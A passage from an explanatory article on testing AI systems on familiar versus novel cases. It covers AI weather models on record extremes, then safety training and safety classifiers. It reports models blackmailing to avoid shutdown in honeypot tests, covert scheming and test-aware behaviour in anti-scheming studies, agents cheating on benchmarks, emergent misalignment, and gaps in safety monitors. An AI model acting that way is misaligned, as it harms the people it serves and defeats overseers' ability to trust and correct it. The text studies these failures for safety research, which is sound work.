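| HRES | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.63 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 0.57 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

For wind, as Zhang and colleagues reported, the AI models are more accurate than HRES over all cases but less accurate on records. For heat, which is more accurate depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the ECMWF analysis, which is common practice but scores each side against the dataset that favours it more. They also scored HRES and versions of two AI models adapted for daily use against the same ECMWF analysis, and HRES was still more accurate on records.

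### The forecaster's dilemma

Nobody knows whether a day will set a record until it is over. Scoring only the record days therefore selects cases by their outcome, which can make a good forecaster look bad.

Suppose the best available information for certain summer days leaves five temperatures equally likely: 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C. The local record is 39 °C. One forecaster always predicts the average, 38 °C, while an alarmist always predicts 41 °C. Their typical errors, in degrees, are as follows.

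| Days scored | Average forecast | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Record days (40 and 42 °C) | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Days more than 2 °C above the record (42 °C) | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Over all days, a forecast of 38 °C gives a smaller typical error than any other single number. It does badly on record days because selecting those days keeps the ones that turned out hotter than expected and drops the cooler ones. Its error also grows with the margin above the record, even though this forecaster has no cap and would forecast 45 °C if the information supported it. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for given information, a perfect forecast of the average is too low on selected extremes, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Errors that grow with the margin are therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

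*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor exaggerated ones. In its simulation of 10,000 cases, a perfect forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, and one that added 2.5 to every value had an error of 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, at 1.61 against 2.12.

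The dilemma applies to GraphCast and similar models because their training penalises squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, so its peaks are not averaged out. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the global assessment's first author, measured the consequences for forecasts of records in 2022. HRES forecast heat records about 1.5 times as often as they occurred, but it missed 47% of them, and 65% of its record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, a newer AI model, forecast heat records only 0.4 times as often as they occurred. It missed 73% of them, and 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. Scoring only the days when records occurred counts the misses but leaves out the false alarms.

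Zhang and colleagues checked for this dilemma in two ways. They compared the trade-off between misses and false alarms at many warning thresholds, and HRES did better than the AI models. They also selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again had smaller errors. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check on their coarser grid, the AI models did better on heat when scored against ERA5, but HRES did better when scored against the ECMWF analysis.

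The dilemma probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lerch and colleagues found that the dilemma fades when outcomes are highly predictable, because the average forecast is then close to what happens. Weather is most predictable a day or two ahead, yet Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at those lead times.

### Scoring every forecast

One remedy is to score all days but give weight only to the part of the forecast that concerns records. There are several ways to do this, and the choice affects which model ranks first. In their October paper, Biegert and colleagues tried three scores on the same forecasts. HRES generally did best when they scored only record days. It ranked last at longer lead times on a weighted squared error that includes false alarms, but that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. No model was consistently best on the third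 score, which first corrects each model's systematic errors and so measures how much information the forecasts contain.

An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), used the information score to evaluate forecasts for 2020. GraphCast scored better than HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time tested. A forecast can be too mild and still be informative. If a forecaster knows that temperatures have often reached 41 °C when a model predicted 38 °C, a forecast of 38 °C is a reason to issue a warning. However, this benefit depends on someone making the correction, and the score uses corrections fitted to the same year it evaluates.

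Probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts, instead of a single number. The share of the ensemble that exceeds the record is the forecast probability of a record. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. In the example above, forecasting the correct probability, 40%, scores 0.36 on record days and 0.16 on other days, an average of 0.24. Always forecasting 100% scores a perfect 0 on record days but averages 0.6 over all days, and always forecasting 0% averages 0.4. The 40% forecast therefore has the best average. A related measure, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, also takes into account how far above the record the forecast and the outcome lie.

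Two papers from October 2026 used these scores to respond to the global assessment. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. For records forecast three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

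Part of this advantage comes from the members of the ECMWF ensemble tending to be too similar, a fault that weather services can correct. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models. However, the corrected ensemble's Brier score improved by only 14%, so the AI models kept a lead.

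Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. Two days ahead, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the ECMWF ensemble for heat (by 18–34%) and cold (by 34–41%). Ten days ahead, they were still better, by 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three models were 16–19% better than the ECMWF ensemble, and GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse.

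Zhang and colleagues tested models that give a single forecast, and expected probabilistic models to face similar limits because they learn from the same data. The October papers show that probabilistic models have nevertheless beaten the ECMWF ensemble on temperature records. These results do not apply to models that give a single forecast, so someone who takes such a model's forecast of 38 °C at face value will still be misled on a day that reaches 42 °C.

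### Which events count as records

Which events count as records depends on the dataset that supplies the temperatures. Wessel and colleagues counted how often 2022 broke the historical records in ERA5. They found 622,799 cases using ERA5 and 795,818 using the ECMWF analysis, with only 317,268 in common. About half of the events that were novel in ERA5 were therefore not novel in the ECMWF analysis. Some mismatches are near misses, with records in neighbouring squares or on nearby days. Others arise because the ECMWF analysis has finer detail over mountains and coasts, or is systematically warmer or cooler than ERA5.

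Scores also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues tested AI ensembles that had been adapted to the ECMWF analysis in their final training. These ensembles clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against that analysis, but their results were mixed when scored against ERA5. An older AI ensemble trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern.

Weather station measurements are a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead, when the forecasts were for a different time of day. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. The AI ensembles missed far more records than the grid data suggested, probably in part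 because a grid square smooths out local peaks.

### Other hazards and greater extremes

In November, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They found that for extremes within the range of past data, AI models mostly do better on temperature and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tend to do better on intensity, such as a storm's peak winds. The evidence on heavy rain is mixed. They concluded that physics-based models have the advantage for record-breaking events, but only a handful of the studies address records, and almost all of those test single forecasts. The review excluded preprints, including the October papers.

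*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and reports that two operational AI ensembles improved on the ECMWF ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But a cyclone doesn't necessarily break a record, so this is evidence about forecasting dangerous weather more than novel weather.

The least certain results concern events far beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in each location's monthly extreme. At two standard deviations above the heat record, the AI ensembles' advantage two days ahead grew to 55–62%. But only 28 cases in 2022 were that extreme, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the advantage came from days without such an event, because the ECMWF ensemble gave these extremes about eight times too much probability.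 On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's, although that comparison again includes only cases where the extreme occurred.

Record-breaking cold gives better evidence of skill beyond the record. There were 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, and all four AI ensembles forecast them better than ECMWF did two days ahead. For wind ten days ahead, two of the three larger AI models did slightly worse than ECMWF.

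Researchers can also test extrapolation by removing extremes from the training data. The review describes an experiment in which an AI model trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class, poorly. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still produced storms beyond the cutoff for withholding. However, they had told it to generate an extreme storm, which is easier than predicting one from current weather.

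Whether an event is novel to a global model also depends on what happened in other regions. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Researchers who studied the case attribute this to similar weather in other regions of the training data. The kind of weather that produced the rain was therefore probably familiar to the models, even though the amount was novel for the region.

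### Sorting cases before the outcome

An evaluator who separates familiar from novel situations risks selecting cases by their outcome. Someone who tested smoke alarms only on nights with a fire, for example, would prefer one that rings constantly. Evaluators can avoid this by sorting cases according to something known before the system acts, such as the content of a request or the current state of the atmosphere. Lerch and colleagues show that weather forecasts can also be grouped by what they predict, since the forecast exists before the outcome. However, a group of cases in which a record was forecast leaves out the records that no model predicted, which are the most dangerous.

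If novelty can only be defined by the outcome, the evaluator can keep every case and use a score that counts both false alarms and misses. Messori and colleagues recommend such scores, along with separate results for events inside and outside the range of the training data. How much each error matters still depends on the user. One study in their review found that HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, and ECMWF's AI model was more valuable where it is expensive.

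Runs N' Poses also sorts drug complexes into bands partly by outcome, because its similarity score uses the measured pose. A complex can fall into the lowest band because its ligand bound in an unexpected way, and a model that predicted the most likely pose would then fail. But success rates also fell steeply when Broster and colleagues sorted complexes by the chemical similarity of the ligands, which a chemist knows before the pose is measured. Sorting by outcome therefore can't be the only reason co-folding models do worse on unfamiliar complexes.

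## Safety training tested near to and far from its examples

Safety training teaches a chatbot or AI agent to refuse harmful requests and not to deceive or harm people in pursuit of a goal. Developers can demonstrate good behaviour in only a limited number of situations and rely on the model to behave well in the rest. Here a situation is familiar if it resembles the safety-training examples and novel if it doesn't. Testers can judge which it is before the model acts, so they avoid the forecaster's dilemma. However, they can't measure familiarity on a single scale like temperature, because a test can resemble the training examples in subject but differ in format, or the reverse.

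### Training on near-copies of a test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models sometimes blackmailed people. In one fictional scenario, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

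*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, describes how the company tried to train this behaviour away. The team measured progress on three scenarios in which the model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Such tests are called honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. As a separate check, the team used an automated alignment assessment, which tests for a much wider range of misbehaviour and was not used in training.

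They first trained the model on near-copies of the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, recorded the model's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it did not misbehave. This had surprisingly little effect. They then added instructions to the scenarios, such as to be open about uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception, and recorded new responses. These contained more reasoning about ethics than the first set, and they removed the instructions before training on them. The table gives the average failure rate on the three honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4. Training data are measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

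| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Runs with the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the near-copies eventually solved the problem on the honeypots, but without a matching improvement on the held-out assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. The effect is similar to exam contamination, except that the developer deliberately put equivalents of the test into the training data.

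In the advice conversations in the last row, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model what to do. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. These conversations are very different from the honeypots, because nobody threatens the model and it only has to give advice. Training on them lowered the honeypot rate by as much as training on near-copies did, with 1/28 as many tokens. Of the models compared, the resulting model also did best on the held-out assessment's overall measure of misbehaviour.

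The two 1% rates come from the same test but support different conclusions. The honeypots are familiar to the model trained on near-copies of them, so its rate is little evidence of how it behaves in other situations. They are novel to the model trained on advice, so its low rate is some evidence that its good behaviour carries over to new situations.

The advice conversations were effective partly because Claude had rewritten each response to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how its models should behave. Without this step, the honeypot rate was 19%, about as bad as the 15% from near-copies with ordinary responses. Good reasoning in the examples therefore seems to have lowered the honeypot rate for both near and far training, which differed mainly on the held-out assessment.

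The honeypots were also not completely novel to the advice-trained model. The process for writing the conversations began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the team, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its interests. The team also compared many datasets on the honeypots, which favours datasets that happen to work on those three scenarios. The held-out assessment is therefore the better evidence, although the comparison covered only a few experimental models.

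Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies. This fits the experiments, though Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways. Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was already familiar with the test from its training. Later models' training data may include descriptions of the scenario, which has been public since 2025. Sonnet 4 finished its initial training too early for its data to include them.

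Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models failed the honeypots because nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the honeypots require the model to act on its own using software tools. In one experiment, they added descriptions of tools to the chat-based training without changing the users' requests. The tools didn't help with those requests, but the honeypot failure rate fell somewhat faster during training. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in the research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. So details that a tester might consider irrelevant can make a scenario novel to a model.

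### Testing whether a model has stopped scheming

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on a study of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The study kept training and test situations separate from the start. The researchers measured covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, counting cases in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

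Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were trained to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. The training situations were narrow and mainly gave the model an incentive to break a rule in secret. The 26 test evaluations also covered other kinds of misconduct, such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test, in settings that ranged from software engineering to game theory. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) adds that the evaluations contained more than 180 environments and that different researchers had built them independently, with different methods.

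Across these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. All the tests were out-of-distribution, so these figures compare each model's behavior in novel situations before and after training. They are better evidence that the training generalizes than an equal drop on near-copies of the training examples would be, but they don't measure the gap in performance between familiar and novel situations.

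The researchers wanted distant tests because a model trained against scheming may either stop scheming or learn to hide it better, and its visible behaviour is the same in both cases. On tests close to the training examples, a model could also pass by learning which particular actions to avoid. Distant tests make passing this way less likely, but they can't rule out concealment, because a model may recognise even an unfamiliar scenario as a test. Apollo Research therefore also asks that the effect of such training hold up when models can tell whether someone is testing them.

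To see whether recognizing a test affected o3's behavior, the researchers edited its written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they inserted them. After the anti-scheming training, o3 made these remarks in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%. Even if all of those samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only about a third of the drop from 13% to 0.4%. Recognition could explain more of the drop if o3 often identifies a test without writing this down.

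OpenAI also measured deception on an internal set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, in which a model may, for example, say it has fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Anti-scheming training roughly halved deception on this set, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a thirtyfold reduction on the 26 evaluations. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods and can't be compared directly, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger. One possible reason is that the 26 evaluations, though varied, were all artificial situations built to tempt a model. They covered subjects far from those in the training examples but may have resembled the examples in looking like tests.

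Later training can also undo part of the improvement. When the researchers trained o4-mini further on skills such as coding, its covert-action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. A failure rate measured after safety training may therefore no longer hold for the finished model.

### Safety training that carries over to other tests

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the score each attempt receives. The OpenAI team added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training but without these conversations. The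 model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating on tasks.

The team also varied the distance between training and test examples by leaving whole subjects out of training. A model trained only on health conversations improved on alignment tests unrelated to health. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health tests. Holding out a subject gives a clear definition of novelty that others can check.

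If the training had no effect, 44 improvements out of 53 would be very unlikely, though the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so they are not 53 independent trials. The count also shows only the direction of each change. A model could improve by 20 points on tests close to its training and by one point on distant ones, and both would count equally.

Using several tests may help safety training carry over to new ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods for small models to address ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents improved the methods over many rounds, guided by scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on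 these benchmarks also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The researchers then used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to test further. This meant the benchmark was no longer a clean test of that method, so they relied on a separate audit that they hadn't used to make any choices. A monitor also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 work sessions, including some cases where agents built training data to imitate the benchmark.

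### Rare categories and distinguishable prompts

The studies so far rely on their designers' judgement of which tests are near and which are far. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the difference in two ways. They took three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards other people had removed, and retrained them to refuse harmful requests. Each training example paired a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, and the training made the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one. The standard method presents the pairs in random order, while the researchers' method presents them in stages, with easier pairs first.

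For their first measure, they had a language model sort every prompt into categories of harm, and counted how often each category appeared in training. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. These categories are rare rather than novel in the first section's terms, because the models had seen some examples of each. The table gives results for some categories, pooled over the three models.

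| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses, standard method | Harmful responses, staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
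| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The gap in harmful response rates between rare and common categories was 13.2 percentage points with the standard method and 3.1 points with the staged method. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the improvement was largest where training examples were scarce, which is true in percentage points. But the staged method removed about three-quarters of the harmful responses in both groups, so rare categories remained about 1.7 times as likely as common ones to produce a harmful response.

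A category's coverage in training only roughly predicts how often the models fail on it. The models never gave a harmful response about child sexual abuse, the rarest category in training, perhaps because such requests are easy to recognise as unacceptable. Illegal activity was one of the most common categories, yet the standard method failed on it about three times as often as on hate and harassment. Failure rates were highest in the catch-all category, which was well represented in training but probably contains borderline requests that are hard to judge.

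Their second measure is how well a simple classifier can separate training prompts from test prompts. The researchers turned each prompt into a vector with an embedding model, as in the search for equivalent exam questions, and fitted the classifier to predict which set the prompt came from. They scored it with the same ranking measure that Zhou and colleagues used for their forecasts, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.503 for two halves of the training data and between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three test benchmarks, so the benchmark prompts were clearly different from the training prompts.

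The classifier test detects a difference between sets of prompts but doesn't show whether that difference matters. Prompts in one set might all be short commands, for example, which would make them easy to separate even if both sets contained requests for the same things. The results suggest caution in interpreting the scores. AdvBench was the easiest benchmark to distinguish from the training data, at 0.998, but with the standard method two of the three models gave fewer harmful responses on it than on either of the other benchmarks. The high scores also mean that the test prompts in the table's "common" categories were familiar only in subject, so the 16.5% failure rate is not a rate for fully familiar situations.

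To test familiar situations, Kumar and colleagues used prompts held out from the same collection as the training data. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the safe response than to the unsafe one. The next table shows this rate for one model, Qwen3-8B, alongside its average rate of harmful responses on the three outside benchmarks.

| Training method | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Harmful responses on outside benchmarks |
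|---|---|---|
| Standard, random order | 86.1% | 38.1% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 86.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradually growing pool of examples | 86.0% | 18.8% |
| Stages, random order within each | 89.2% | 34.1% |
| Stages with a growing pool (the researchers' method) | 88.8% | 13.3% |

A developer who chose by the familiar score would pick the method in the fourth row, which gave harmful responses more than twice as often as the researchers' method. The method with the lowest familiar score came second on the outside benchmarks. Part of the mismatch may arise because the two columns measure different skills. Ranking two given responses is easier than writing a safe one, and a model can rank the safe response higher but still write unsafe answers. Even so, a standard check on held-out training data did not show most of the difference between the methods.

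*aiXamine* (2026) presents a similar view of safety training in general. It found that safety behaviour varied between categories of risk even in leading models, and it compared safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does not generalise to new ones.

### Models that misbehave in familiar contexts

Failures can also be concentrated in familiar situations. Earlier research found that a model trained to write insecure code may begin to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Developers have tried to prevent it by mixing good examples with the bad ones, by adding good examples afterwards, or by writing training prompts that present the bad behaviour as acceptable. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested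 whether these remedies remove the problem or only hide it from standard tests.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were normal and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it eight standard questions designed to reveal misbehaviour, along with a sea-themed version of each. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. One of these came from a user who was bored on a road trip, and when the trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

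The effect was larger with insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same eight questions, asked in the standard way and in a form that resembles the training examples.

| Model and training | Standard questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
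| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the questions differed from the standard ones only in asking for the answer as a Python string. In the last row, the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, as the training prompts had. Here the familiar–novel gap is negative. In the first row, the failure rate is about 22 points lower on questions unlike the bad training examples than on questions that resemble them. All of these models would have passed a test that used only the standard questions.

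The remedies still helped, and in the third row 10,000 ordinary conversations brought misaligned answers down to a low rate even in the risky format. In all four cases, the models had trained on deliberately bad data, which a careful developer would try to remove. But Dubiński and colleagues argue that some bad examples are likely to get through, diluted among good ones, and their mixtures imitate this situation.

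It can be hard to guess which prompts a model will treat as familiar. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction and rarely or never did without it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. That prompt shares most of the instruction's words but has the opposite meaning, so a tester who measured similarity by meaning would have placed the two far apart.

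Even good training data can cause this kind of problem. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. The models then gave more sexist answers to questions about people, and the rate of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on examples that encouraged scientists to keep and share research data had a similar effect on questions about users' private data, where the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

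On three general alignment tests, none of the models trained on these two sets gave misaligned answers more than 4% of the time. The models behaved well on the training examples and mostly well on unrelated subjects, but failed on questions with a similar structure to the training examples and a different context. Testing only the most and least familiar questions would have missed these failures. By contrast, the drug-binding models' success rates declined steadily as complexes became less familiar.

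Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the rates don't apply to everyday questions about privacy or gender. When they reworded the questions, the failure rate fell but stayed well above its original level. Adding good answers on the affected subject to the training data reliably helped, but adding general safety examples did not. To use this remedy, a developer has to know which subject is affected, and Bakman and colleagues argue that inspecting the training data is not enough to find out. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) nevertheless tries to predict from training data which failures a model will develop. It tests its forecasts on cases where both the model and the dataset are new to the forecaster, and holds back the five most capable of 17 models for the test.

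### Rules that a model has read about but not practised

Developers can't demonstrate every good behaviour, so some also train models on descriptions of it. In alignment midtraining, a model that has finished its initial training but can't yet hold a conversation learns from documents, such as essays, news articles or stories, that describe how an AI should act. The aim is for the model to apply the described principles in situations that later training doesn't cover. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail. The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning.

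Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this in an invented world where everything the model knew about the rules came from the experiment. The model assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter with seven clauses. All seven appeared in the midtraining documents, but the model needed only five to get the later practice examples right. Familiar situations depend on those five clauses, and novel ones depend on the other two.

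Models followed the practised clauses as well as could be expected, whether or not they had read the documents about the charter. On the unpractised clauses, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, made the right choice 53% of the time after reading the documents and 19% of the time without them. For a smaller model, Gemma 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading helped, but a perfect record on the five practised clauses would have been a poor predictor of performance on the other two. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

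In a second experiment, the crew that the charter favoured was always also the cheapest in the practice examples, so the model could not tell from them why a choice was right. After reading about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of later cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 practice examples (2%) with ones in which the cheaper crew was chosen against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in ordinary chats it still described the charter correctly and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, much as before. A developer who relied on asking the model about its principles would have missed the change.

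Baines and colleagues also tested models on an invented version of the programming language Python. Practising four of its rules made the models worse at following four others they had not practised. Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, and the researchers expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they copied. The tasks are also much simpler than deciding whether to blackmail someone, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

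In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* measured how the effect of midtraining changes as tests become less similar to the training documents. OpenAI trained one model on fictional accounts of AIs that behave well, another on accounts of AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on accounts of good behaviour did best and the one trained on accounts of bad behaviour did worst. On most chat tests, these two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

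These results only partly conflict with Anthropic's. OpenAI's documents were scenarios in which an AI picks a good or bad action, while Anthropic's discussed a whole set of principles and the reasons behind them. Anthropic also followed the documents with harmlessness training, which OpenAI left out to isolate the documents' effect. Even so, a developer who tested OpenAI's models only on the multiple-choice questions would have expected a difference in agents' behaviour that did not appear in the agent tests.

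## Safety classifiers tested on kinds of failure they were not trained on

Because safety training leaves gaps, many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that flags conversations containing anything that looks unsafe. The developer can then block the chatbot's reply or send the conversation to a person for review. A classifier can wrongly flag a harmless conversation or miss an unsafe one. Its miss rate, the share of unsafe conversations it fails to flag, is a safety-relevant failure rate. Researchers usually report recall, the share it does flag, so a classifier with 90% recall misses 10% of unsafe conversations.

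Safety classifiers learn from conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A failure is familiar if those examples include failures of its kind, and novel otherwise. Sheahan (2026) points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some kinds of failure only appear once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, so novel failures are to be expected.

### Guaranteeing that a failure is new

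Testing an existing classifier on novel failures is hard because developers train classifiers on very large safety datasets. A tester would have to discover several kinds of failure that nobody has trained on, and developers would then probably train the next generation of classifiers on those too.

Results for existing classifiers are therefore only suggestive. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier missed 15% of one curated set of violations but 46% of a set of attacks on tool-using AI agents, with similar false alarm rates. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that one classifier's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, while another's fell by only 6.5 points. In both studies, the new material may simply have been harder.

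Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own classifiers. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes a training set of 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts come from a public collection. A language model wrote replies at a requested level of harmfulness, and another model judged how harmful they were. The set leaves out the seven kinds of failure that make up the test groups. Anyone using the benchmark may build a classifier only from a pretrained model and this training set, so the test failures stay novel however much safety data companies collect.

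In three of the seven groups, the prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts and only the chatbot's replies are of a new kind. In the other four, the prompts are new as well.

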